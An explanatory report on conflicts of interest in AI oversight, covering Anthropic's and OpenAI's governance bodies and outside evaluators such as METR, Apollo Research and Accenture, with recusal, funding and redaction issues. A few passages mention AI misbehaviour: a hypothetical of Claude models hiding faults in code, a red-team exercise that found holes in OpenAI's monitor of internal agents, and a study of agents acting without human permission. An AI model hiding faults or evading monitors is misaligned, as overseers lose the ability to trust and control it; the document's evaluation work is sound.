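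*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In early October, loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out that the trust agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might change or dissolve the trust.

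### The founders' votes and shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders control a different special share through a company they jointly own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. It lapses if the number of founders in their company stays below three for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

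The trustees, who own no stock, can limit the founders' power by choosing most of the board. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock, can together overrule the trust.

Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares and a stake of about 1.4% for each founder. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, a figure from reports before the listing, each stake is worth about $28 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost each founder $2.8 billion, compared with $20,000 for Hanna, the evaluator in the earlier example.

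The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they have done so, the same fall would still cost each of them about $570 million, so the pledge reduces the conflict but does not remove it. A founder may also care about the causes that receive the money. Giving away stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1% vote.

Related parties, such as insiders and large investors that also do business with a company, create further conflicts. Anthropic's prospectus describes the main holders of one class of non-voting stock as "strategic business partners", and Amazon and Google are among them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports from documents filed with the prospectus that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes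 the shares of two charities. The cap and the lack of votes limit the partners' formal power. But if a safety delay put part of that $30 billion at risk, the board would have a reason to avoid the delay even if no director owned shares.

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trustees | Anthropic's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds equity | The Foundation owns 26% and a warrant; the 2025 conditions don't cover members' own shares | No trustee | Dario and Daniela Amodei, about 240 million shares each |
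| Who gets paid | The 2025 conditions don't cover members' pay | All trustees, but with no share of profits | The Amodeis work for the company as chief executive and president |
| Who chooses them | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees; the founders helped choose the first ones | The trust chooses four, and the founders' vote normally decides the other three |
| Who can remove them | The 2025 conditions don't say | Unpublished rules, as of October 2026 | The trust can remove its four |

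OpenAI's shareholders can also remove directors, but only from the company's board. They can do so by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors who put the mission first. Kolter and Christiano do not sit on the company's board, so investors cannot vote them off it, and they also avoid divided loyalties.

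### Where recusal works and where it breaks down

Recusal suits an outside investment because the investment creates a conflict of interest in only a few decisions. Suppose a safety committee makes 50 decisions a year, and one member owns shares in a firm that sells monitoring software to the developer. If two of the decisions concern that software, she can recuse herself from those two and take part in the other 48. But if she owns shares in the developer itself, all 50 decisions could affect her wealth.

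The problem gets worse when several members have the same tie. If a seat on OpenAI's company board had counted as grounds for recusal in November 2025, Kolter would have made the committee's decisions alone.

The OpenAI Foundation's announcement documents one recusal connected to OpenAI, but it applies to Christiano's other job. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models, where he will step aside from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal covers all evaluations because a test of a rival's model could also affect OpenAI. It protects the government's judgement, but the agency loses an experienced evaluator of frontier models. He could not make a similar promise to OpenAI's committee, because all of its work concerns the company's models.

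The Californian conditions require OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies for directors' outside interests. A majority of directors must also have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the board itself decides who meets that standard. Not For Private Gain argues that some directors OpenAI counts as independent have links to the company through other organisations. A director whose firm wanted to sell something to OpenAI could leave the room while the others decided. Outsiders would be more confident that this happens if OpenAI published each recusal and the reason for it.

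Anthropic had its own recusal rule before the listing. Its chief executive could break a tied board vote only if he had no conflict of interest in the matter, according to loops. The rule is easy to apply to a contract with a firm in which he has invested, but much harder to apply to a model release, since his shares give him an interest in nearly every one. If those shares counted as a conflict, he could hardly ever break a tie on the decisions that matter most.

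Absences can also shift power within the board. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes he left because of a conflict of interest. In early October his seat was still empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Amodei able to break ties. On a full board, the recusal of one of the trust's four directors would likewise remove its majority for that vote, much as recusal changed the odds on the invented panel of seven. The trust could avoid this by approving a substitute in advance.

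### Four tests of the two boards

The trustees' judgement probably benefits most from not owning stock, much as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers gave better advice when they refused the conflicted pay. OpenAI's rule that members must consider only the mission is weaker protection, because members may still have the interest they are supposed to ignore. Even without stock, the trustees may favour Anthropic, since they advise its leaders and may come to feel part of the company. In the experiments on company valuations, agents paid a flat fee still favoured their own side.

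Outsiders have little information they could use to correct for any remaining bias. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies govern themselves because the law requires them to publish so little. Most of the committee's decisions are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can learn from its track record, as large investors did with stock analysts. Not For Private Gain asks the attorneys general to demand that each important safety decision be recorded in writing when it is made. If the record included forecasts, the attorneys general could later check whether members had been too optimistic.

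The independence of both bodies also depends on where they get their information. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. If the only risk assessment they read is management's, it could anchor their judgement even if none of them owns shares. Embedded evaluators, or full-time staff who answer only to the committee, could give it a second opinion. Anthropic's trustees are a step further from safety decisions because they influence them mostly by choosing directors.

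Neither structure covers every tie that matters. Cuéllar owned no Anthropic stock as a trustee, but he moved straight from the trust to a senior job at the company. The remaining trustees can see from his move that a job there is possible, and a bar on owning stock does not change that. The move does not show that he went easy on Anthropic. At OpenAI, keeping Christiano off the company's board does not end his friendships with people he worked with until 2021.

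### Do owners make safer directors?

Some people would deny that a stake in the company is a problem. Directors owe duties to the company, and a director with much of her wealth in it has a strong reason to want it to survive. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, government bans and the loss of customers. An independent trustee with no shares would lose far less if the company collapsed. The founders' 50.1% vote may also help, because it protects them from shareholders who want quick profits.

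This argument works best when the company itself would pay for its mistakes. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and releasing a new model would add $10 billion to its value if all goes well. With probability *p*, the release causes a disaster that destroys the company. The owners gain on average if

(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × 1,000,

which means that *p* must be below about 1%. So owners who think clearly would refuse to release a model with a 2% chance of disaster. An owner with 1.4% of the shares has the same cut-off as an owner with all of them, because the possible gains and losses shrink together.

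Now suppose that a successful release would also bring $10 billion of benefits to other people, and that the disaster would cost them $9 trillion. The release makes everyone together better off on average only if

(1 − *p*) × 20 > *p* × 10,000,

or when *p* is below about 0.2%. If the risk is 0.5%, the owners should want to release the model and everyone else should want them not to. Share ownership cannot close this gap, because owners can't lose more than their shares are worth.

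The gap is wider for harms that the company would survive. If attackers used a model to shut down a power grid and nobody could identify the model, its developer might lose nothing. A disaster that threatened everyone would be different, because directors would fear for their own lives whether or not they held shares.

But the argument for ownership also assumes that owners estimate the risk correctly. A director who would put the risk at 1.5% with no stake in the company might sincerely put it at 0.5% with billions of dollars invested. In the example, she would then approve a release that was bad even for the owners. She would do so despite wanting the company to survive, because her stake had lowered her estimate of the risk.

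OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety, while Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people the company affects. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the state's attorney general as the legal representative of the OpenAI charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", and she can go to court on their behalf. Not For Private Gain points out that in a public benefit corporation without a charity in control, such as Anthropic, only shareholders can take legal action if directors grossly neglect the public purpose. People living near a vulnerable power grid might be able to claim damages after an attack, but they could not use the directors' duty to stop the release.

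## Evaluators' staff: shares, past jobs and job offers

Unlike a company safety board, an outside evaluator often tests models from several developers, so a staff member with a tie to one developer can work on another's models. Recusal is therefore far more practical for evaluators than for boards, provided the evaluators' rules identify the right ties. The published rules deal better with shares and current jobs than with past jobs, job offers and friendships.

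### What the published rules cover

Apollo Research has the simplest rule. If it considers someone to have a financial interest in an organisation, it recuses them from evaluating that organisation. If Hanna worked there and her team reviewed five developers in turn, her $200,000 of shares in one of them would keep her out of one review in five.

The rule does not mention shares in a rival. If Hanna owned those instead, a damaging report might raise their value by sending customers to the rival, or lower it by scaring investors away from the whole industry. Apollo's published rules also do not mention past jobs, job offers or relatives' shares, though Apollo presents the published rules as only some details of an internal policy. A job offer may well count as a financial interest, as it does for US federal employees, depending on how Apollo interprets the phrase.

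METR's commitment to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest is broader, because it isn't limited to money and can cover ties such as an old friendship. But someone has to decide whether a particular friendship is a conflict, and whether disclosing it is enough. For such cases, US ethics rules for federal employees use the test of whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the employee's impartiality. This kind of test can cover ties that nobody thought to list. It is weaker in a small organisation, because the person applying it is probably a manager who already trusts the evaluator and needs her for the project.

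Developers can also set conditions on evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. "Evaluators" here could mean the evaluating organisation, its staff or both.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a common standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum and also has its own independence policy, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

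### The gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman, who also led the research on undisclosed industry ties among social media researchers, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He imagines a brother and sister who start a developer and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up. According to Bak-Coleman, the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would not reveal any of these conflicts.

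The wording of the employment question supports his point about the job offer. Evaluators must state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". They can truthfully answer no about someone who left the developer last month or will start there next month. Other conflict policies cover a longer period. Bak-Coleman gives the example of the journal *PNAS*, which counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

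A rule that covers only past ties is not enough either, because a job offer concerns future work. The table shows which of four possible ties between Hanna and the developer under review each kind of rule would cover.

| Hanna's tie | AEF-1's employment question | US federal recusal statute | A 48-month look-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works there part-time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is negotiating a job there | No | Yes | No |
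| Left eight months ago and sold her shares | No | No | Yes |
| Finished consulting there three years ago | No | No | Yes |

However, AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. On a plain reading, this general condition covers the brother's job offer and his sister's shares. Bak-Coleman is right about the specific questions, but an evaluator who hid such an offer would still break the standard.

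How much the gap matters depends on how people apply a general duty to disclose. An evaluator who is sure that a job offer hasn't influenced her might report no conflict, just as the social media researchers left out ties they thought irrelevant. She would find it much harder to answer no if the form asked whether the developer had offered her a job.

People involved in the forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after an earlier post in which he criticised forum members' ties to the industry. The standard's defenders could argue that its full title refers only to "minimum operating conditions" and that evaluators are free to do more. That is a fair defence of the document, but it would not help readers who took a completed checklist as proof of independence.

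### Job talks during an assessment

One of Bak-Coleman's examples concerns METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

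According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the assessment recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, since job talks are not employment, but a reader who looked only at that answer would have missed the talks. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have made the talks public itself, even though the employment question did not require it to.

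Under METR's policy, a conflict that appears in a report should be one that METR has not fully mitigated. Bak-Coleman's account leaves open when the talks began, what the evaluator worked on and whether METR restricted that work. These details matter because an evaluator who checked some calculations in August and first heard from a recruiter in late October would have had little opportunity to favour Anthropic. She would have had much more if she had interviewed Anthropic's managers while hoping they would hire her, and then drafted the conclusions.

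A possible job can be a stronger incentive than shares. Suppose Hanna earns $200,000 a year and a developer might hire her for $800,000, the same fourfold rise as in Bak-Coleman's story. If a harsh report reduced her chance of getting the job from 50% to 40%, it would cost her, on average,

0.10 × ($800,000 − $200,000) = $60,000

in the first year alone. That is three times the $20,000 she stood to lose on her shares. She might not think of it as a cost at all, because nobody has promised her anything.

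Readers of METR's assessment would also have had trouble correcting for any bias from the talks, because it is unclear which way the talks would push an evaluator. Evidence that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research might alarm regulators, but it might also impress people about to buy the company's shares. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have leaned towards a higher estimate or a lower one. Readers could at least have guessed which way the buyers' agents in the valuation experiments were biased.

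METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore could not check that evidence either. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Evidence this ambiguous leaves room for unintended bias, as the auditors' unclear cases did.

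Recusal suits job discussions well because they have a fairly clear beginning. An evaluator can tell her manager about the first serious contact and leave the project that day. METR may have done something like this, and the disruption would have been modest, since it would have lost one person from one assessment.

An evaluator who enters job talks during an assessment would have to stop working on it, as well as stay out of the final sign-off. Bak-Coleman notes that heart-disease guideline panels in the United States let a member with a tie to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie. Evaluators generally write a joint report, so they may have no vote to exclude her from. If talks began in week 9 of an 11-week assessment, she would already have shaped much of the analysis, and a colleague would need to recheck the parts that depended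 on her judgement.

### Past jobs

Evaluators recruit from developers for good reasons. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where problems tend to appear and which of a company's explanations are plausible. Bak-Coleman describes two people who later evaluated models from a company they had worked for.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. The report evaluated OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Cunningham had written openly about the move on his own website. A reader of the report would still have had to know his name and look him up to learn about it.

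Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI might be used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, which describes the model's safety testing. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Unlike Cunningham's, his tie includes earlier work on the model. A finding that OpenAI had missed a serious problem could reflect badly on the system card's contributors. But persuasion and mental health are different subjects, so he may not have been judging anything he had tested himself.

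Neither example shows that an evaluation was biased. A past job can influence someone for or against a former employer, since they may feel loyal to old colleagues or may have left after a quarrel with them. Disclosure also does less for past jobs than for shares, because an evaluator can sell shares but can't undo a past job.

Temporary recusal can deal with a past job. Former employees know most about a developer's systems just after they leave, which is also when their friendships and loyalties are likely to be strongest. A two-year bar on evaluating a former employer would therefore lose the team some useful knowledge. The team could recover part of it by sending the recused evaluator written questions about how the company works, while others run the tests and draw the conclusions. The recused evaluator could still use her general skills to evaluate other developers.

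### Family and friends

The gap Bak-Coleman illustrates with a sister's shares is also common outside AI. The FDA's form and the federal judges' rule would not automatically cover a sister's holdings, though the FDA can consider close relationships separately. An AI evaluator could do the same by asking staff whether anyone they are close to works for the developer or has a large stake in it. Staff would not always know, but those who knew of such a tie could step aside.

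Friendships are harder to deal with because so many people in the field have them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also said that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself altogether under the independence rules for financial auditors. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict, and Gyges adds that the accounting firm's managers should not have such a history with the company's managers either.

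METR's statement supports only part of this argument. It describes strong social ties, which could mean anything from regular lunches to a shared home, and Gyges gives no evidence there of how many people on a particular assessment had which kind. But the point about managers is important. An evaluator whose best friend works at Anthropic can work on Google's models instead, but her recusal achieves little if the friend is her director's, because the director still decides who works on the assessment, reads the draft and influences everyone's career.

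A shared office creates a similar problem. When most of an organisation's staff see a developer's employees every day, there may be nobody suitable to replace someone who steps aside. The organisation could move to another building, or bring in reviewers from a different city or profession to check its conclusions. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Staff would still have friends at the developer, but they would no longer decide which of those friendships matter.

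### The small pool of qualified people

Stricter rules might exclude so many people that too few are left to do the work. METR, one of the best-known evaluators in the world, lists 25 technical staff on its website, apart from its leadership. Gyges puts its total staff at about 35 and considers this far too few to oversee Anthropic, which employs thousands.

Demand for evaluators is also growing. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluation workforce as new and review the laws that will rely on it. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require an assessment every six months. California has created an official designation for organisations that can demonstrate expertise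 and independence, though developers there don't have to use a designated organisation.

An example helps to show how many people this might take. Suppose there are five large developers, and eight people spend 11 weeks on each assessment, about as long as METR spent analysing Anthropic's data. With two assessments of each developer a year, the work comes to

5 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 880 person-weeks,

or 20 people working 44 weeks each. Now suppose that all 20 used to work for one of the five developers, with four from each.

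| Rule on past jobs | People available to assess each developer |
|---|---|
| Disclosure only | 20 |
| Nobody may assess a former employer | 16 |
| Nobody may assess a former employer or its competitors | 0 |

Each assessment needs eight people, so the field can easily keep former employees from assessing their old companies. Barring them from assessing competitors too would leave too few evaluators, because the leading developers all compete with one another. Disclosure would therefore have to be enough for a past job at a competitor, though not for a current one, which the evaluator can leave.

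Staff at real evaluators are less evenly spread across past employers. If 14 of the 20 had come from the same developer, only six would be left to assess it. Some skills are also scarcer than a headcount would show. If Hanna is the only one of the 20 who understands power grids, her absence could leave that part of an assessment to people who don't. The evaluator could then borrow a specialist from elsewhere. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend subcontracting and groups of organisations for audits that need more expertise than one auditor has.

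The shortage of experts is a weaker reason to tolerate shares, because a ban on owning them excludes only people who can't or won't sell. Private companies often restrict sales of their stock, so some staff can't sell, at least for a while. Evaluators could assign these staff to other developers' models until they can.

Banning shares for the whole assessment team would be better than banning them only for the person who leads it. The lead has the most say over what to test and how to describe the results, but the people who run the tests also make choices that the lead may never see, such as when to stop looking for a way around a safeguard. A ban for the whole team would also be simpler to check, and it would leave enough evaluators. In the example above, even if three of the 20 evaluators owned shares in the same developer, 17 would still be available to assess it.

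People who think that disclosure and recusal are enough can also point out that both critics learned of METR's ties largely from METR. Gyges quotes METR on its social ties and praises its candour, and Bak-Coleman found the job talks in its disclosures. The resulting public criticism may encourage METR to manage its conflicts more carefully. But it may equally teach less scrupulous evaluators to say nothing, since an evaluator with the same ties and no disclosures would have given both writers less to criticise. This is a reason to require every evaluator to answer the same specific questions.

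### Jobs that nobody has offered yet

An evaluator may hope to work for a developer long before anyone contacts her, just as FDA committee members could hope for payments after a meeting. If hoping for a job were grounds for recusal, much of the field might be disqualified.

Brundage and colleagues propose a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, along with mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. The contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although being listed doesn't mean that a person or employer endorses every recommendation. The cooling-off proposal deserves some extra weight because it would limit the contributors' own careers.

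For people who join an evaluator from a developer, a cooling-off period can work like the time-limited recusal described above. For people leaving an evaluator, it delays the reward. Suppose Hanna would earn the extra $600,000 a year for the next four years if the developer hired her now. A harsh report that lowered her chance of the job by ten percentage points would cost her $240,000 on average. If she had to wait a year, she would earn the higher salary for only three years. The average cost would fall to $180,000, so her incentive to soften the report would be a quarter weaker. The wait would also make evaluation less attractive to people who planned to spend a year or two at a non-profit before returning to a developer.

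Embedding evaluators inside developers is likely to strengthen these hopes. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, with more than 200 signatures, that called on all frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators. Staff who spend months inside one company will make friends there, and its managers will see how good they are at their jobs. Recusal will also be harder, because a staff member who reviews five developers in turn can skip one, but someone embedded full-time at a single developer would have to give up the posting. Evaluators could limit both problems by moving staff to a different developer every few months, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide.

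## Evaluators as organisations: fees, donors and access

An evaluator can reassign a staff member who has a conflict of interest, but reassigning staff doesn't help when the organisation itself has the conflict. If METR depended on Anthropic for money or access, all its employees would share the conflict, so METR would have to step aside as a whole. The assessment would then go ahead only if another evaluator could replace it.

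Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers by how much they may see. In October 2026, METR was the only one in the top tier, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic eventually wants several evaluators in that tier, but for now, if METR withdrew, nobody outside the company would have the same view of its work.

### Fees

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Anthropic says neither source exists yet. It has given itself until 15 December 2026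 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture seems large enough to pass the financial test. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years. Even if Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the managers who run the Anthropic account could lose a much larger share of their own business if Anthropic left.

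The operational test is harder to pass. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Suppose Accenture's evaluators found that Claude models sometimes hide faults in the code they write. The finding would embarrass Anthropic, and it could also cast doubt on software Accenture had already built with the tool.

Apollo Research charges developers market rates but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation. It therefore earns the same for a harsh report as for a mild one, which removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but it still has an incentive to please developers who might hire it again.

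Suppose an evaluator charges a flat $500,000 per review, and after each review the developer hires it again with probability *r*. The expected number of further reviews is

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.9, the evaluator can expect nine more reviews, but only four if a reputation for harshness lowers *r* to 0.8. The five lost reviews are worth $2.5 million, five times the fee for the current review.

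Fees still have advantages. They make developers pay for checking the risks they create, and they let an evaluator grow without courting donors. An evaluator with five customers paying equal fees could also survive losing one, though losing a fifth of its income would hurt.

A developer that pays an evaluator may control what the evaluator can disclose, as well as whether it gets more work. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, original mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

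Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had ruled out earlier disclosure and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. An evaluator that has signed such a clause can't disclose the tie, so it has to refuse the clause at the start, when it may need the money most.

Despite the funding, Epoch AI published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had. In April 2025 it tested the released version and reported a score of about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

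A developer can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic took part in a $50 million funding round in 2025 for Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. When Goodfire assesses OpenAI, one of its shareholders stands to gain if a rival does badly. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity in the company they evaluate would not cover this, because Anthropic holds equity in Goodfire and OpenAI is the company under review. Goodfire could decline to assess Anthropic's rivals, but that would leave it few frontier models to work on.

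### Donors and free tokens

METR has not accepted fees or other funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, including donations they direct others to make. Its donors are mainly foundations and individuals. It also has some support from the UK government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

The ban on employees' money may require evaluators to forgo large sums. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away would be worth about $157 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Even a tiny part of that would pay for a great deal of evaluation, but it would also tie evaluators' budgets to Anthropic's share price. The ban therefore matters more now than when the shares were worth little.

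METR's ban on donations, as worded, covers employees but not investors. Someone who had invested millions in Anthropic could apparently donate to METR, even though a junior engineer there could not give $100. This gap matters because several of the richest supporters of AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic.

Anthropic's announcement of its 2021 funding round named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, among the others. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has made several grants to Epoch AI. The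 2021 investments do not show what these investors own today, or whether they have set the shares aside for charity.

Gyges traces a longer chain of connections from Coefficient Giving to METR. Under its old name, Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that METR split off from. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

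A fall in a developer's share price should have little direct effect on the budget of an evaluator whose donor holds the shares. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $1 billion in a developer's shares, and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. If a harsh report lowers the share price by 10%, the foundation loses $100 million, or 1% of its assets. If it then cut every grant by 1%, the evaluator would lose $50,000. If the report annoyed the foundation enough to end the grant, the evaluator would lose the full $5 million a year.

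It matters more whether donors like these would punish harsh findings. They may well welcome such findings, having given money to an organisation that looks for dangers in AI. But people who have staked their fortune and reputation on the idea that Anthropic is the careful developer might find evidence against it unconvincing, without noticing that their stake is the reason. An evaluator can protect itself by having many donors, none of them large. METR's funding summary names its main donors but gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any of them.

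Recusal doesn't help here either. METR could return one donor's money, but it couldn't stop assessing Anthropic each time it traced a grant to an Anthropic investor. Disclosure is easier, but it would be of little use to readers unless it included the amounts and the donors' holdings.

METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and estimates that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars. METR can't spend them on salaries, so they are less tempting than cash. But it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and an organisation that has planned a year's research around free tokens would have trouble if they stopped.

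METR could solve this for released models by paying the normal price with donors' money, but it can't do so for unreleased models because developers don't sell access to them.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's three tiers set out what each kind of evaluator gets, as 春夏冬 describes them:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic thinks a narrow investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
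| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | About the same as in tier 2 |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, desks and access to internal tools. They don't see customers' data or legally privileged documents, and they normally don't see the models' architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak the design by accident, and because the design seldom bears on risk. The six work separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other research.

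Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category it may redact before publication. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, or that it got less access than it needed. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was.

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would, like Anthropic, let evaluators in. Outsiders had already done some work there. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, reported that a three-week exercise inside OpenAI had found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

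Anthropic designed the three tiers itself, and Stanciuc notes that no common standard exists for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. An evaluator that found a developer's terms too restrictive could ask for better ones, but its strongest threat would be to leave, and then the public would learn nothing.

### Redactions in the November assessment

When METR assessed AI's effect on Anthropic's research, Anthropic had more freedom to redact than under the October terms. It could remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence on this basis. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

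Readers can still check part of the result. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After adding everything it saw in private, METR settled on about twice the earlier rate and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The private evidence therefore hardly narrowed the range. But METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and the public has much less evidence for checking that guess.

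*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons could be true, and the second is a safety reason as well as a business one. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reasons, and an outsider could not tell the difference.

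Besides redacting the final report, a developer can limit what an evaluator learns in the first place. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but the decision left METR unable to verify a claim that many people want verified.

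METR disclosed the dropped check. It also disclosed that the evaluator in job talks with Anthropic had turned down an offer and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that evaluator's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Developers have more direct control over shorter pieces they publish themselves. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and drafted a summary for the document that Anthropic publishes with each model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text, but readers can't see which words changed. METR was not paid for the work.

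### How access dependence changes a report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains an unusually frank account of what an evaluator does to keep its access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. None of the four had the right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a real improvement on earlier arrangements.

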